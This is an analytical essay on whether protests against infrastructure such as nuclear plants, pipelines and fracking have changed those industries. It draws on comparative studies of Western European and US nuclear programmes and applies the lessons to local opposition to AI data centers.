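# Does protest against infrastructure change the course of a technology? The record of nuclear power, pipelines and fracking, and what it predicts for AI data centers

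## What would it mean for a protest to change a technology's trajectory?

Infrastructure-targeted protest is organized opposition to a facility, or a type of facility, that an industry needs. Opponents usually rely on demonstrations, lawsuits, public hearings, ballot measures and local bans. Some only want to keep the facility out of their own town. Others oppose the technology itself and fight the plant or pipeline because it is the part of the industry they can reach. They hope to affect the technology's trajectory, meaning how much of it companies build, how fast, in what form and under what rules.

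Most of the historical record comes from nuclear power, oil and gas pipelines, and fracking (cracking rock with high-pressure fluid to release oil and gas). Campaigners fought all three for years, at many sites and under different laws, and enough time has passed to count what companies built. The same question now applies to AI data centers, buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that by November 4, 2026, US voters had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centers and had favored tighter controls in 46.

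### Four results that are easy to confuse

The most direct result a campaign can achieve is to stop a project. In Peculiar, Missouri, residents organized against a $1.5 billion data center that Diode Ventures wanted to build, and in October 2024 the city moved to strike data centers from its zoning ordinance, which ended the proposal. Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* catalogs this case and other local opposition in the United States up to March 2025.

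Data Center Watch counts delayed projects separately from blocked ones. A project is blocked when officials refuse a permit or the developer withdraws in the face of local opposition. It is delayed when lawsuits, longer reviews or demands for changes have upset the timetable but the developer is still seeking approval. The headline figure combines $18 billion of blocked projects with $46 billion of delayed ones. The difference matters a great deal to an industry, because a delayed project can still be built. Delays can also lead to cancellation, however. The largest project on the delayed list was a $24.7 billion development in Prince William County, Virginia. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026) reports that Compass, one of its two developers, has since pulled out.

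A project may also move after a protest. The developer Tract withdrew a $14 billion data center proposal in Arizona in May 2024, after nearby residents pressed local authorities not to rezone the land. In August it announced a similar project near the airport in Buckeye, this time with the mayor's support. The residents stopped the project near them, but it is unclear whether the data center industry lost anything.

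Campaigners against a technology usually want its industry to end up smaller or different. Measuring that requires looking beyond individual sites. Kolb's *Protest and Opportunities* compares nuclear power in 18 industrialized democracies and calculates, for the years before the 1986 Chernobyl accident, the percentage of planned nuclear capacity that each country never built. That percentage describes the technology's trajectory, whereas the approval, alteration, delay or cancellation of one contested reactor is a site-level outcome.

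A change in a technology's form deserves as much attention as a reduction in its size. The company DC Blox withdrew a plan for a data center of up to 195,000 square feet near Richmond, Virginia, and in February 2025 proposed a 65,000-square-foot building on the same site, farther from houses. If every developer had to do the same, the industry would take a different form even if its total size did not shrink. According to *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2010), sociologists who study protest have largely stopped asking whether a movement "succeeded" and instead ask what influence it had. A movement can miss its stated goal and still win substantial benefits for the people it represents, and those people can also gain things that the movement did nothing to bring about.

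### Displacement, substitution and the replacement share

Two processes can undo the effect of a blocked project. Displacement occurs when a company builds the blocked facility, or one like it, somewhere else, as Tract proposed to do. Substitution occurs when something different does the same job: a coal plant generates the electricity that a nuclear plant would have generated, or trains carry the oil that a pipeline would have carried. The replacement share, written r, is the fraction of the blocked capacity that displacement and substitution together make up. The lasting effect of a set of blocked projects is then

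net reduction = blocked capacity × (1 − r)

Take an invented country whose utilities plan 100 power plants of equal size, and suppose protest blocks 10 of them.

| Replacement share r | Plants' worth of capacity replaced | Net reduction | Reduction as a share of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 plants | 10% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 plants | 5% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1 plant | 1% |

In all three rows, ten communities fought and all ten won, so a list of local victories would look the same. But the effect on the country's electricity supply differs by a factor of ten, entirely because r differs.

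The formula measures the loss of capacity to do a job, such as supplying power or moving oil, which is sometimes the wrong quantity. Suppose the 10 blocked plants are nuclear, r is 0.9, and the nine replacements are four nuclear plants at other sites and five coal plants. The power supply has shrunk by one plant, but the nuclear industry has shrunk by six. Someone who fears reactor accidents would call that a large gain, while someone who worries about air pollution might call it a loss. To measure the effect on the size of one technology, r should include only displacement. When campaigners want to reduce what the facility delivers, as when they oppose a pipeline to keep oil in the ground, r should also include substitution in full.

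Delay is better measured in plant-years than in plants. If protest makes 10 plants open three years late, the country loses 30 plant-years of output but still gets all 10 plants. The formula also leaves out any effect on projects that nobody protested, for example when a fight at one site frightens off investors elsewhere.

Published totals of blocked projects rarely subtract replacements. Data Center Watch treats a new proposal at a nearby location as a distinct project, so its $18 billion blocked total includes Tract's $14 billion project even though a similar plan followed within months. If that plan, in Buckeye, replaced the project completely, r for the whole list would be at least 0.78, and the net reduction would be about $4 billion. The true r could be lower, because an announced project may not be built.

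### What would have happened anyway

"Blocked capacity", the first term of the formula, should include only facilities that companies would have built if nobody had protested. Claims about the effect of protest depend on this counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the protest. By the standard of Amenta and colleagues, a movement had an impact if the result would not have appeared without it. In the invented country, suppose 6 of the 10 blocked plants would have failed anyway for lack of money. Protest then blocked 4 plants, and with r at 0.5 the net reduction is 2 plants out of 100, compared with 5 if all 10 are counted.

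Failure of this ordinary kind is very common. In the United States, the developer of a power plant must apply to connect it to the grid. Of the capacity that applied between 2000 and 2020, only 13% was running by the end of 2025 and 75% had withdrawn, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory data that the American Public Power Association summarized in July 2026. The previous edition, Berkeley Lab's *Queued Up* (2025), gave nearly the same proportions for applications through 2019. Even among developers who had signed a connection agreement, more than 40% withdrew. These figures cover power plants of every kind, and they probably overstate how often projects would fail without protest, because developers also need land-use permits and local opposition probably caused some of the withdrawals. Even so, a cancellation alone is weak evidence that protesters caused it.

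Data centers have a similar surplus of proposed projects. Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells data on the industry, point out that by April 2026 the Texas grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410 gigawatts of new large loads, mostly data centers. The state's record peak demand is about 85 gigawatts, so most of those projects can't be built, regardless of local opposition.

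Campaigns also tend to face weak targets. Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that local opposition often kills speculative projects, which have no equipment on order and no grid agreement, but rarely even slows a funded project already under way. Their article defends their firm's own forecasts, so "rarely" calls for some caution, though the article does describe a large exception. Local governments also often adopt a moratorium (a temporary legal halt on permits or construction) where there is little to halt. Maine's legislature passed what would have been the first statewide ban on new data centers, which the governor vetoed in April 2026, when developers had plans for less than 5 megawatts in the whole state.

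That exception is an Oracle data center campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. Oracle told investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect first power in 2029. They give three causes: a plan for on-site gas generation that sat just under a pollution threshold, a new gas pipeline that ran into trouble with state and federal agencies, and organized opposition that slowed every step. Part of the delay can be traced to the opponents. When the state regulator put off its permit decisions by three months, it cited some 7,155 public comments, along with the applicant's intention to amend its filings. The rest is hard to divide among the three causes. Data Center Watch likewise warns that attributing delays only to opposition "oversimplifies" a mix of regulation, power supply, incentives and market conditions.

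The choice of cases can make a movement's influence harder to judge. Kolb observes that comparative studies of nuclear power repeatedly cover countries with strong anti-nuclear movements, such as France, Germany, Sweden and the United States, and seldom cover those with weak ones. A researcher who studies only strong movements can't tell whether strength mattered. Amenta and colleagues reviewed 45 articles covering 54 movements and found that all but four of the movements had some positive influence, but the sample leaned heavily toward the largest movements. Of 24 analyses of labor, Black civil rights and feminism, 3 found weak influence or none, while 13 of the 30 analyses of other movements found weak, absent or negative influence.

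To avoid studying only places that protested, the sociologists Doug McAdam and Hilary Boudet began *Putting Social Movements in their Place* (2012) with 20 American communities where companies had proposed risky energy projects, whether or not anyone objected. McAdam reports in *What Do We Know About Movement Emergence and Success?* that only one community developed an opposition movement, and it was short-lived. That community accounted for 24 of the 28 protests, while in almost a third of the communities people came to welcome the project for its jobs. Because communities that fight a project are unusual, a simple comparison of contested and uncontested sites will also reflect whatever else sets the contested ones apart.

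Public opinion is the hardest of these to separate from the effect of protest. A council may reject a plant because people protested, but if they protested because the town already disliked the plant, the council might have rejected it anyway. *Do Protests Work?*, a review posted on an online forum, holds that observational studies can never tell these apart, so it admits only natural experiments, in which something unrelated to the protesters' cause, such as the weather, affects who turns out. (Its author discloses a donation to a group that organizes protests against AI, and a hope of finding that protests work.) That standard would leave very little to say about infrastructure, where such experiments are probably scarce. Amenta and colleagues accept a wider range of evidence. A historian can make a convincing case by using documents to show that a campaign changed what leaders planned,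 what a proposal contained, how key legislators voted, or how quickly officials carried out a decision. This method works best when combined with comparisons across states or countries, but even then disputes persist. Kolb notes that some scholars doubt whether protest caused the cutbacks in nuclear programs at all.

### Town, country, world

The measured effect of a protest depends on the area considered. If a county blocks a plant and the company builds it in another county in the same state, the replacement share, r, is 0 for the first county and 1 for the state. A claim about a protest's effect can't be checked unless it states the area it covers.

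Estimates of how much opposition has slowed data centers depend on what is counted. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. In October, SemiAnalysis reviewed more than 300 local moratoriums project by project, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. It found about 21 gigawatts of data centers in the areas they covered and judged that only about 2.3 gigawatts, in three projects, were likely to be late. It expected 38 gigawatts to come online nationwide in 2027. Those figures leave out a pause by the Texas environmental regulator, which may matter more than the local bans. The two tallies are compatible because Data Center Watch adds up the announced value of every project that opposition affected, including projects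 that might never have found a customer, while SemiAnalysis estimates how much expected capacity will arrive late. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* argues that a moratorium can give a community time to decide what it wants but won't slow the national momentum behind projects already under way.

A protest that shrinks a technology in one country may not shrink it worldwide. If a country gives up part of its nuclear program and buys electricity from reactors across the border, its own nuclear industry is smaller, but the continent's may not be. Conversely, a campaign that fails to stop a plant may still push a government into stricter rules for every later plant, and a town-by-town count would record that campaign as a defeat.

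## How can a fight over one site affect a whole industry?

A campaign against one plant affects its industry only if it changes what companies do at other sites, including sites that nobody is fighting over. That can happen in six main ways. Delay makes the contested plant more expensive, and other companies notice. Lenders who fear delay charge higher interest. A government responds to one dispute with rules that apply to every later project. Builders finish fewer plants, so they learn less about building them cheaply. A local dispute becomes a national political issue. People elsewhere copy a campaign that worked.

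### What a delay costs

A company that builds a power plant spends money for years before it can sell any electricity, and interest accumulates the whole time. Cost estimates often leave out this interest and give an "overnight" cost, which is what the plant would cost if it were built in a single night. According to Synapse's *Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* (2008), Lew Hay, the head of the utility Florida Power & Light, said in 2008 that suppliers kept quoting overnight costs of $2,500 to $3,500 per kilowatt. He thought the full cost could be twice that after adding land, cooling towers, interest, inflation and overruns.

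Suppose a company spends its budget evenly over T years and pays interest at a yearly rate i, compounded continuously. Then

final cost = budget × (e^(iT) − 1) / (iT)

where e is about 2.718. The first dollar gathers interest for all T years and the last dollar for none, and the fraction is the average growth across all of them. For a plant with a $4 billion budget and interest at 10%, six years of construction gives a final cost of about $5.5 billion. Ten years gives about $6.9 billion, although the company has bought nothing extra.

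The timing of a delay matters as well as its length. Here is the same plant with four years lost at different points:

| When the four years are lost | Final cost |
|---|---|
| No delay | $5.5 billion |
| Before any spending | $5.5 billion |
| Spread through construction | $6.9 billion |
| A complete halt halfway through | $7.0 billion |
| After all the money is spent | $8.2 billion |

The second row leaves out inflation and the cost of holding the land. In the last row the plant is complete but can't open, so four more years of interest multiply the full $5.5 billion by e^0.4, or about 1.5.

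Interest is only part of an owner's loss, because a late plant also earns its income late. *Conflict translates environmental and social risk into business costs* (Franks, Davis and colleagues, 2014) reports that conflict cost a $3 billion to $5 billion mining project roughly $20 million for each week of delayed production. Interest at 10% on $4 billion, the middle of that range, would be about $8 million a week.

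Protest adds these costs only if it holds up the project longer than everything else. If a plant has to wait three years for a grid connection anyway, a lawsuit that ends after two costs the owner little more than legal fees. Some utilities can also pass overruns on to their customers, though regulators may try to prevent it. MPR News' *Building costs rise at US nuclear sites* (2012) reports that Southern Co. had to promise Georgia's regulators it would build new reactors at its Vogtle plant on budget, because officials remembered the huge overruns on the first two.

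### Early and late opposition

Judging by the table, an owner loses most if opponents stop a plant after it is complete, but a completed plant is also the hardest to stop. Suppose this plant will be worth $6 billion on the day it opens. A company that expects to finish it in six years for $5.5 billion will go ahead, for a profit of about $0.5 billion. If the company knew that construction would take ten years and cost $6.9 billion, it would not start.

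Now suppose the company finishes on time and only then runs into a four-year delay. It has already spent the $5.5 billion and can't get it back. If it waits, it gets a plant worth about $4 billion in today's money ($6 billion divided by 1.5) instead of scrap. So it waits, loses about $2 billion compared with its plan, and opens the plant.

Before construction, a company has little to lose by leaving a site, and even a modest rise in expected cost can persuade it to go. But it can then spend its budget in another town. Early opposition therefore tends to stop the project at one site, but much of the effect is lost when the company builds elsewhere. Late opposition usually fails to stop the plant, but it can cause a loss that other companies remember. There is some evidence from mining and oil that projects are easier to stop early. *Costs of Company-Community Conflict in the Extractive Sector*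 finds that suspension or abandonment was a particular risk during feasibility studies and construction, before a project began to operate.

### The price of capital

A company can't know whether protesters will hold up its plant, so it has to allow for the chance. The $6 billion plant would earn about $0.5 billion if all went well and lose about $1.5 billion if a four-year delay came at the end. If the company put the chance of that delay above roughly one in four, the plant would lose money on average, and the company wouldn't start. In principle, then, a few long fights over completed plants could prevent projects in places with no opposition.

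Lenders can make the same calculation and charge for the risk. At 12% interest instead of 10%, the six-year plant costs $5.9 billion instead of $5.5 billion even if nothing delays it, and annual payments over 30 years are about 25% higher. EPRI, a research institute for the electric power industry, attributes the heavy financing costs of many large reactors to project management, licensing and public acceptance risks, which affect both construction time and the cost of capital. It adds that smaller reactors might cost more per kilowatt but could be quicker to build and cheaper to finance. If so, fear of delay could affect the kind of reactors that companies build as well as their total capacity.

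An expensive project can deter others regardless of why it was expensive. The two newest reactors at Vogtle, which joined the grid in 2023 and 2024, were the most expensive in American history. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *Financing the Nuclear Future* argues that much of the extra cost came from problems that wouldn't recur, yet no utility seems willing to order another large reactor.

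The effect on an industry depends on whether lenders can tell risky sites from safe ones. If they can, they charge more only at contested sites, and builders move to friendlier towns. Otherwise, they charge every project more. In August 2026, *Crece la oposición en EE.UU. por la construcción de centros de datos* (Azhar and Bautzer) reported that lenders were scrutinizing the financing of American data centers as community opposition grew. That scrutiny could raise borrowing costs only at contested sites or across the industry. A company that builds out of its own profits is less exposed to lenders, but its shareholders may still react. *Economic Outcomes of Social Movements* (Giugni and Grasso, 2019) cites research in which protest caused companies' share prices to fall.

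### Rules that outlast the dispute

A company can't escape a national rule by moving to another town. In the invented country with 100 planned plants, a safety rule that added 5% to the cost of each would cost the industry as much as five plants, even if every local campaign failed to stop its plant. Campaigners also don't have to win the rule again at each site. Amenta and colleagues observe that once officials enforce a policy, its benefits continue until someone acts to end them.

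Rules can also raise the cost of plants already under construction, since a redesign adds work and the extra time adds interest. After the 1979 meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, American plant operators had to spend more to meet new safety rules. Because the accident prompted those rules, protesters had at most some influence over how strict they were. MPR News reports that in the same period utilities also overestimated demand, designed plants while building them, struggled to manage huge workforces and faced soaring interest rates. How much each factor added to the cost of American reactors is still disputed.

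This route fails if companies can leave the jurisdiction. Giugni and Grasso describe corporations settling where regulation suits them, which makes governments that compete for investment less willing to regulate. A mine has to be where the ore is, so its owner has less choice. A higher level of government can preempt a lower one, taking away its power to decide. Some rules also help an industry, because a company that knows exactly what a permit requires faces less risk of delay.

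### Learning by building

In many industries the cost of a unit falls by a fairly steady percentage each time the total number built doubles. If each doubling cuts the cost of a power plant by 10%, protest that blocks 10 plants out of 100 raises the cost of the last one by less than 2%. Protest that blocks three of the first four raises the cost of the next one by about 23%, because the industry misses two doublings. Protest could therefore raise costs much more for a young technology than for an established one.

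If protest only moves a plant to the next county, the industry loses no experience, because builders learn just as much there. Building a plant abroad also provides some of that experience. But experience is useful only if the industry keeps ordering plants. Georgia Power now knows how to build a modern large reactor, but it hasn't ordered another.

Delay can also send buyers to a competing technology. Imperial College London's *Construction delays make new nuclear power plants costlier than ever* describes a study in *Energy Policy* suggesting that, given the cost of delays, decision-makers might prefer lower-risk sources such as wind and solar. Each order that moves to a competing technology gives its builders more practice.

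### National politics and imitation

American antinuclear protest was rare in the early 1970s, when opponents worked mainly through official channels, according to Giugni's *Useless Protest* (2007). It rose abruptly between 1976 and 1979, after people occupied or blockaded the sites of planned plants at Seabrook, New Hampshire, and Diablo Canyon, California. Those actions drew national attention and encouraged others across the country. Protest peaked after Three Mile Island and then fell quickly, partly because the industry nearly collapsed and left the movement without targets.

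Data centers have moved from local to wider politics much faster. By June 2026 they had gone from a largely technical matter of economic development to a subject of local and state policy debate (PYMNTS, *Community Resistance Emerges as Major Obstacle to US Data Center Expansion*, 2026). A month later, more states were considering a pause (Royal, *More states are considering putting a pause on data centers*, 2026).

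Amenta and colleagues divide lawmaking into setting the agenda, writing the bill, passing it and carrying it out, and they find that protest has the most influence on setting the agenda. National attention also brings in opponents with more money and a wider reach, and a national government that favors the industry may preempt state or local rules.

People elsewhere can copy a victory only if they hear about it, face a similar project and have similar legal powers. A county without a zoning code can learn little from one that used its code to beat a developer. Local limits on data centers have multiplied quickly, though some towns would probably have passed them without an example to follow. Companies learn from these fights too. Giugni and Grasso note that corporations have developed strategies for dealing with protest, and the simplest is to avoid places where they expect it.

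### Why the people in charge give in

Most of these routes depend on a decision by somebody: a developer, a lender, a council or a legislature. The political scientist Joseph Luders built a general theory of such decisions from the American civil rights movement. Luders (2010), in *The Logic of Social Movement Outcomes*, asks why the targets of a movement give in to its demands. His answer is that they compare two costs. Disruption costs are the losses that the movement causes them. Concession costs are the losses they expect from doing what it asks. Each combination leads to a different response, as Turner and De Fazio, in *Vacillators or Resisters*, summarize:

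| | Conceding costs little | Conceding costs a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Disruption costs little** | Conformer: follows local custom | Resister: holds out |
| **Disruption costs a lot** | Accommodator: gives in | Vacillator: alternates between token concessions, negotiation and repression |

This fits the difference between early and late opposition well. A developer that has paid only for an option on some land can leave cheaply, so trouble at a few hearings may be enough to make it an accommodator. The owner of a completed reactor faces high costs whether it gives in or holds out, and will probably vacillate. A national government that considers the technology vital will resist unless protest threatens something it values more.

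How much a company loses by giving in also depends on what protesters demand. DC Blox could agree to a smaller building farther from houses and keep its Virginia site, whereas a ban would have ended the whole project. In *Local Struggles* (2010), another chapter of the same book, Luders adds that the targets of protest consider what third parties will do. For a plant, those would include lenders, customers and other politicians.

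Turner and De Fazio tested the theory on Northern Ireland, using cabinet papers and letters from 1968. William Craig, the home affairs minister, faced pressure from both civil rights marches and his loyalist supporters. Under the theory, he should have vacillated. Instead he banned the marches, kept resisting and lost his post. Turner and De Fazio suggest that ideology or emotion outweighed his calculation of what he stood to lose. A government committed to a technology for prestige or security might accept similar losses.

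### Allies and public opinion

Amenta and colleagues argue that no tactic works everywhere. In their approach, called political mediation, a movement gains influence when politicians or officials think that helping it would serve their own goals, or that ignoring it would harm them. Of the 50 positive effects in the studies they reviewed, 47 varied in size with some other factor, most often which party was in power. They argue that an American movement with far-reaching aims probably needs a favorable party in power, an issue already on the agenda, strong organization, credible claims and a way to punish its opponents, such as campaigning against them in elections. Smaller gains, such as getting an issue onto the agenda, need much less.

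Giugni is more skeptical. He counted protests in the Sunday and Monday editions of the *New York Times* from 1975 to 1995 and compared each year's total with the following year's change in policy. For nuclear power, he measured policy by the nuclear share of electricity and the number of construction permits. Antinuclear protest on its own had no detectable effect on either. Nor did it seem to work indirectly, by first winning over politicians or the public. But when many protests coincided with strong public opposition to new plants, the nuclear share of electricity grew more slowly the next year, although permits showed no such pattern.

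Even that result is weak. It comes from 16 yearly observations, meets only the loosest usual standard of statistical significance and does not control for other causes. Giugni advises caution and expects that controls would shrink the effect of protest further. The one-year gap is a bigger problem, because reactors take many years to build, so a protest can hardly change the next year's output.

Giugni and Yamasaki's *The Policy Impact of Social Movements* (2009) reanalyzed data from the United States, Italy and Switzerland, allowing five years for nuclear policy to change. They marked each factor as present or absent in 30 periods and looked for combinations that preceded a policy change. They again found that protest did best alongside allies or favorable public opinion, and that environmental movements had more influence than antinuclear ones. But the eight antinuclear periods alone give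 little evidence that protest changes policy. Policy changed after one of the four periods with high protest (Italy in 1986, the year of the Chernobyl accident) and one of the four with low protest (Switzerland in 1988–89). The Swiss change might owe something to the protests there in 1986.

Their data also show no change in American policy after the protests of 1977–79, even though Giugni writes that the American industry nearly collapsed after 1979. This is probably because the data track the output of nuclear electricity, which kept growing in the 1980s as utilities finished reactors they had ordered years earlier. If protest had raised costs or frightened lenders, new orders would have fallen first, and a fall in orders can take more than a decade to affect output.

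## Did protest decide which countries built nuclear power?

In the 1970s France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany all had strong movements against nuclear power that used many of the same arguments. By 1988 France got 70% of its electricity from reactors, slightly more than it had planned, while the other three countries had cut back or set limits. Kitschelt (1986), in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest*, attributed these different outcomes mostly to how the four states worked.

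A state's political opportunity structure is the set of features, such as courts, federalism and parties, that make it easy or hard for outsiders to affect policy. Kitschelt divided it into openness, which is how easily new demands get into politics, and capacity, which is how well the state can carry out what it decides. A state is more likely to be open if it has many parties, a parliament that can make policy without the executive, loose ties between ministries and interest groups, and a workable way to build a majority out of many demands. It is more likely to have high capacity if power is centralized, the government controls much of finance and industry, and courts seldom interfere.

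| | High capacity | Low capacity |
|---|---|---|
| **Open** | Sweden: opponents work through parties and official channels, and policy changes | United States: opponents work through hearings and courts, and policy stalls |
| **Closed** | France: opponents turn to confrontation, and policy stays the same | West Germany: opponents use both confrontation and lawsuits, and policy stalls |

A political system's openness predicts which tactics opponents choose and whether officials give them a hearing, while its capacity predicts whether the government can finish its program despite them. In the two low-capacity states, opponents could obstruct reactors but rarely block them outright. Kitschelt notes that no appeals court in either country had permanently revoked a reactor's license, so lawsuits hurt the industry mainly through delay.

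He also considered a rival explanation, that governments protect nuclear power more firmly in countries without strong oil companies of their own. This fits France and the United States. But West Germany and Sweden also had fairly weak energy industries, and both retreated from a full commitment to nuclear power.

The theory is plausible, but four countries are too few to test it. Each box of the table holds only one country, so anything else unique to France could explain the French result equally well.

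### Eighteen countries instead of four

Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements* extended the comparison to 18 countries. He measured the share of intended reactors that each country's industry had to give up before the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, excluding reactors that ran for a time and then closed for purely technical or economic reasons.

| Share of intended reactors given up before Chernobyl | Countries |
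|---|---|
| 100% | Austria, Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg, Norway |
| 34–60% | Netherlands (60%), Switzerland (44%), United States (40%), Spain (39%), Germany (34%) |
| 8–25% | Italy (25%), Finland (20%), Sweden (8%) |
| 0% | Belgium, Canada, France, Japan, United Kingdom |

Kolb then used a rank correlation to check which features of a country went with a high share. A rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, on a scale from −1 to 1. He ran it once for all 18 countries and once without Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, where opponents were trying to keep nuclear power from starting.

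| Feature | All 18 countries | 14 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict over nuclear power among political parties | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Public hostility to nuclear power | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Openness of political institutions | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| Strength of the antinuclear movement | 0.34 | 0.37 |

The strength of the movement had no statistically significant effect in either group. France and West Germany both got the highest score for strength, yet France gave up nothing. The Dutch movement scored 3 out of 8, and the Netherlands gave up most of its program. Openness mattered only in the 14 countries that had started on nuclear power. Kolb argues that a government with nothing invested can drop nuclear power to avoid a fight. Once it has spent heavily, it won't change course, so opponents have to obstruct individual plants, which is easier in a country with independent courts and strong regional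 governments.

The five complete victories in the first table together removed far less capacity than the United States did by giving up 40% of its nuclear program. Ireland had planned only one plant, at Carnsore Point, and Norway already got nearly all its electricity from hydropower. Brutschin, Cherp and Jewell (2021), in *Failing the formative phase*, argue that national markets limited the spread of nuclear power. If they are right, some small countries might have gone without nuclear power even if nobody had protested. Kolb, however, thinks country size only appears to matter because the countries that had yet to start nuclear power were small.

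A larger problem is that Kolb's measure counts every abandoned plan as one that opponents prevented. Some utilities gave up reactors because demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had forecast. Kolb replies that opponents often delayed plants long enough for the slowdown to appear before construction began. That is probably right for some plants, but protest was then only part of the cause, and Kolb's percentages count it as the whole cause.

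The comparison also depends on which year's forecasts are used as the baseline. Other researchers had used forecasts from 1974, and found that Switzerland built 48% less than forecast and France 150% more. Measured against forecasts from 1977, Switzerland built 19% more than forecast, and measured against those from 1982, France came within about 1%. The 1974 forecasts did not include the expansion that followed the oil crisis, and the later ones already allowed for what Swiss protesters had achieved.

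### Which came first, opinion or policy?

Kolb found that countries where the public opposed nuclear power gave up more reactors, which suggests that movements win by persuading voters. Koopmans and Duyvendak (1995), in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, think the effect ran mostly the other way, with abandoned reactors turning the public against nuclear power. For eight countries, they measured the gap between the share of electricity planned in 1974 to come from nuclear power and the share it supplied in 1988. They compared that gap with the antinuclear majority in surveys, which is the percentage who found the risks unacceptable minus the percentage who found nuclear power worthwhile.

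| Country | Planned share | Actual share, 1988 | Antinuclear majority, 1978 | Antinuclear majority, 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 68% | 70% | 2 | −3 |
| Belgium | 50% | 66% | 12 | 6 |
| Switzerland | 44% | 37% | −2 | 10 |
| West Germany | 47% | 34% | 11 | 19 |
| United Kingdom | 43% | 19% | −32 | 1 |
| Netherlands | 43% | 5% | 26 | 27 |
| Italy | 43% | 0% | −24 | 46 |
| Denmark | 23% | 0% | −3 | 49 |

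(The Swiss opinion figures come from referendums in 1979 and 1990.)

In 1978 the French and Belgians were more hostile to nuclear power than the Danes and Italians, but by 1987 they were less hostile. Koopmans and Duyvendak conclude that people came to accept the reactors when they saw no chance of stopping them, and that those whose government stopped building took this as a sign that something was wrong with the technology.

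The case that government policy shaped public opinion is stronger for France than for Italy. The Italian government closed its plants only after the 1987 survey, which followed the Chernobyl accident, so Italian opinion probably changed first. Kolb's evidence on Denmark also weakens the case. In August 1976 the prime minister, Anker Jørgensen, learned from polls how strong the opposition was and declared that nuclear power would need broad public support, and the plans stopped. Danish polls from these years differ widely, so it is hard to say how hostile the public was when he decided. Politicians may well have reacted to opinion, which may then have hardened after they acted.

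Britain's anti-nuclear movement was very weak, and most of the delays there came from problems within the industry, yet the country missed its planned nuclear share by more than half. Koopmans and Duyvendak assume that the other seven countries would have come close to their plans without protest. Given Britain's record, part of the shortfall in those countries probably had other causes too.

They also counted participants in antinuclear protests from 1975 to 1989. Per million inhabitants, there were 26,000 in West Germany, 24,000 in Switzerland, 15,000 in the Netherlands and 9,000 in France. The two smallest movements were the most successful and the least successful of the four. Partial success seems to keep a movement going, whereas defeat discourages people and victory leaves them with only harder targets. Comparing the size of protests with their results is therefore a risky way to judge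 their effect, because the results also affect the size.

### Parties competing for office

A later project led by Wolfgang Müller and Paul Thurner followed nuclear policy in Western Europe through the Fukushima accident of 2011. In *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy*, a chapter on public opinion, protest and Green parties, Thurner, Dolezal and colleagues (2017) argue that neither a critical public nor large protests were enough to turn policy against nuclear power. In *Conclusion*, Müller, Thurner and Schulze (2017) draw on seven detailed case studies, shorter accounts of the other West European countries, and statistics to explain nuclear policy by party competition. Nuclear power became one of the issues over which the large mainstream parties competed, and these parties readily changed their positions when doing so could win or keep them office.

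This fits Kolb's finding that conflict among parties had the strongest link to abandoned reactors, and Giugni's doubts about whether protest has much effect by itself. But protest can still matter, because politicians seldom fight over a question that nobody has raised, and in several countries protesters raised the question of nuclear power. In West Germany, the parties kept it out of the 1976 election campaign, but a few weeks later a violent confrontation at a building site made it a national issue.

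### Germany, Austria, Sweden, France and Italy

That confrontation was at Brokdorf, near the North Sea, but the West German movement had become widely known the year before at Wyhl, a village on the Rhine. In February 1975 a few hundred people occupied the site of a planned reactor there. Police removed them, but within days several thousand people occupied it again. In March a court in Freiburg halted construction because it did not believe that a pause would cause a power shortage. The occupation lasted most of the year, and the plant was never built.

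Opponents won few victories like Wyhl, and the larger effect came through rules and delay. Amid the protests, parliament amended the atomic law to require every precaution that science and technology made possible, which gave judges a great deal to examine. In 1977 courts suspended construction at four plants. The government then made new licenses depend on a workable plan for nuclear waste, and officials issued no construction licenses between July 1977 and July 1982. Utilities finished almost every plant they had already begun, but only three later projects went ahead. Kolb cites a 1981 estimate that delays and changing safety requirements had raised the cost of nuclear electricity from 6.1 to 14.7 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour. The estimate appeared in the nuclear industry's own magazine, and the industry had reason to blame its opponents.

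Germany's exit from nuclear power took much longer. The Social Democrats called for it in 1986, after Chernobyl, and passed it into law in 2002 in coalition with the Greens. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010 and reversed that decision the next year, after Fukushima. The last three reactors closed in April 2023, 48 years after the occupation at Wyhl.

Austria also gave up nuclear power, after a referendum in November 1978 on whether to open its only nuclear plant, which was already complete, at Zwentendorf on the Danube. The governing Social Democrats had called the referendum because they expected to win. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had tied his own future to the result, which gave conservative voters a reason to vote no, and most leaders of the conservative party urged them to. Voters rejected the plant by 50.47% to 49.53%, a margin of about 30,000 votes. Kolb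 thinks the opponents would almost certainly have lost without the conservative leaders. Parliament then banned nuclear power, and nearly every party came to defend the ban. Müller titled a chapter on Austria "From Party Competition Accident to State Doctrine", according to the outline in Müller and Thurner's *Phasing-out and Phasing-in Nuclear Energy in Europe*.

Zwentendorf, in Austria, is an exception to the rule that completed plants are the hardest to stop. Voters made the decision rather than the plant's owner, and many were influenced by their opinion of Chancellor Bruno Kreisky.

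Sweden held its referendum in March 1980, a year after the accident at Three Mile Island, and offered voters three options. All three would eventually end nuclear power, but two of them, which together won 58%, allowed the country to finish its program of 12 reactors first, when only six were running. Parliament set 2010 as the end date, but utilities brought the other six into service by 1985, and Sweden ended up with one of the world's highest shares of nuclear power in its electricity. Sweden does not fit Kolb's pattern well, since it had some of the fiercest party conflict in his sample and gave up only about one reactor in 13.

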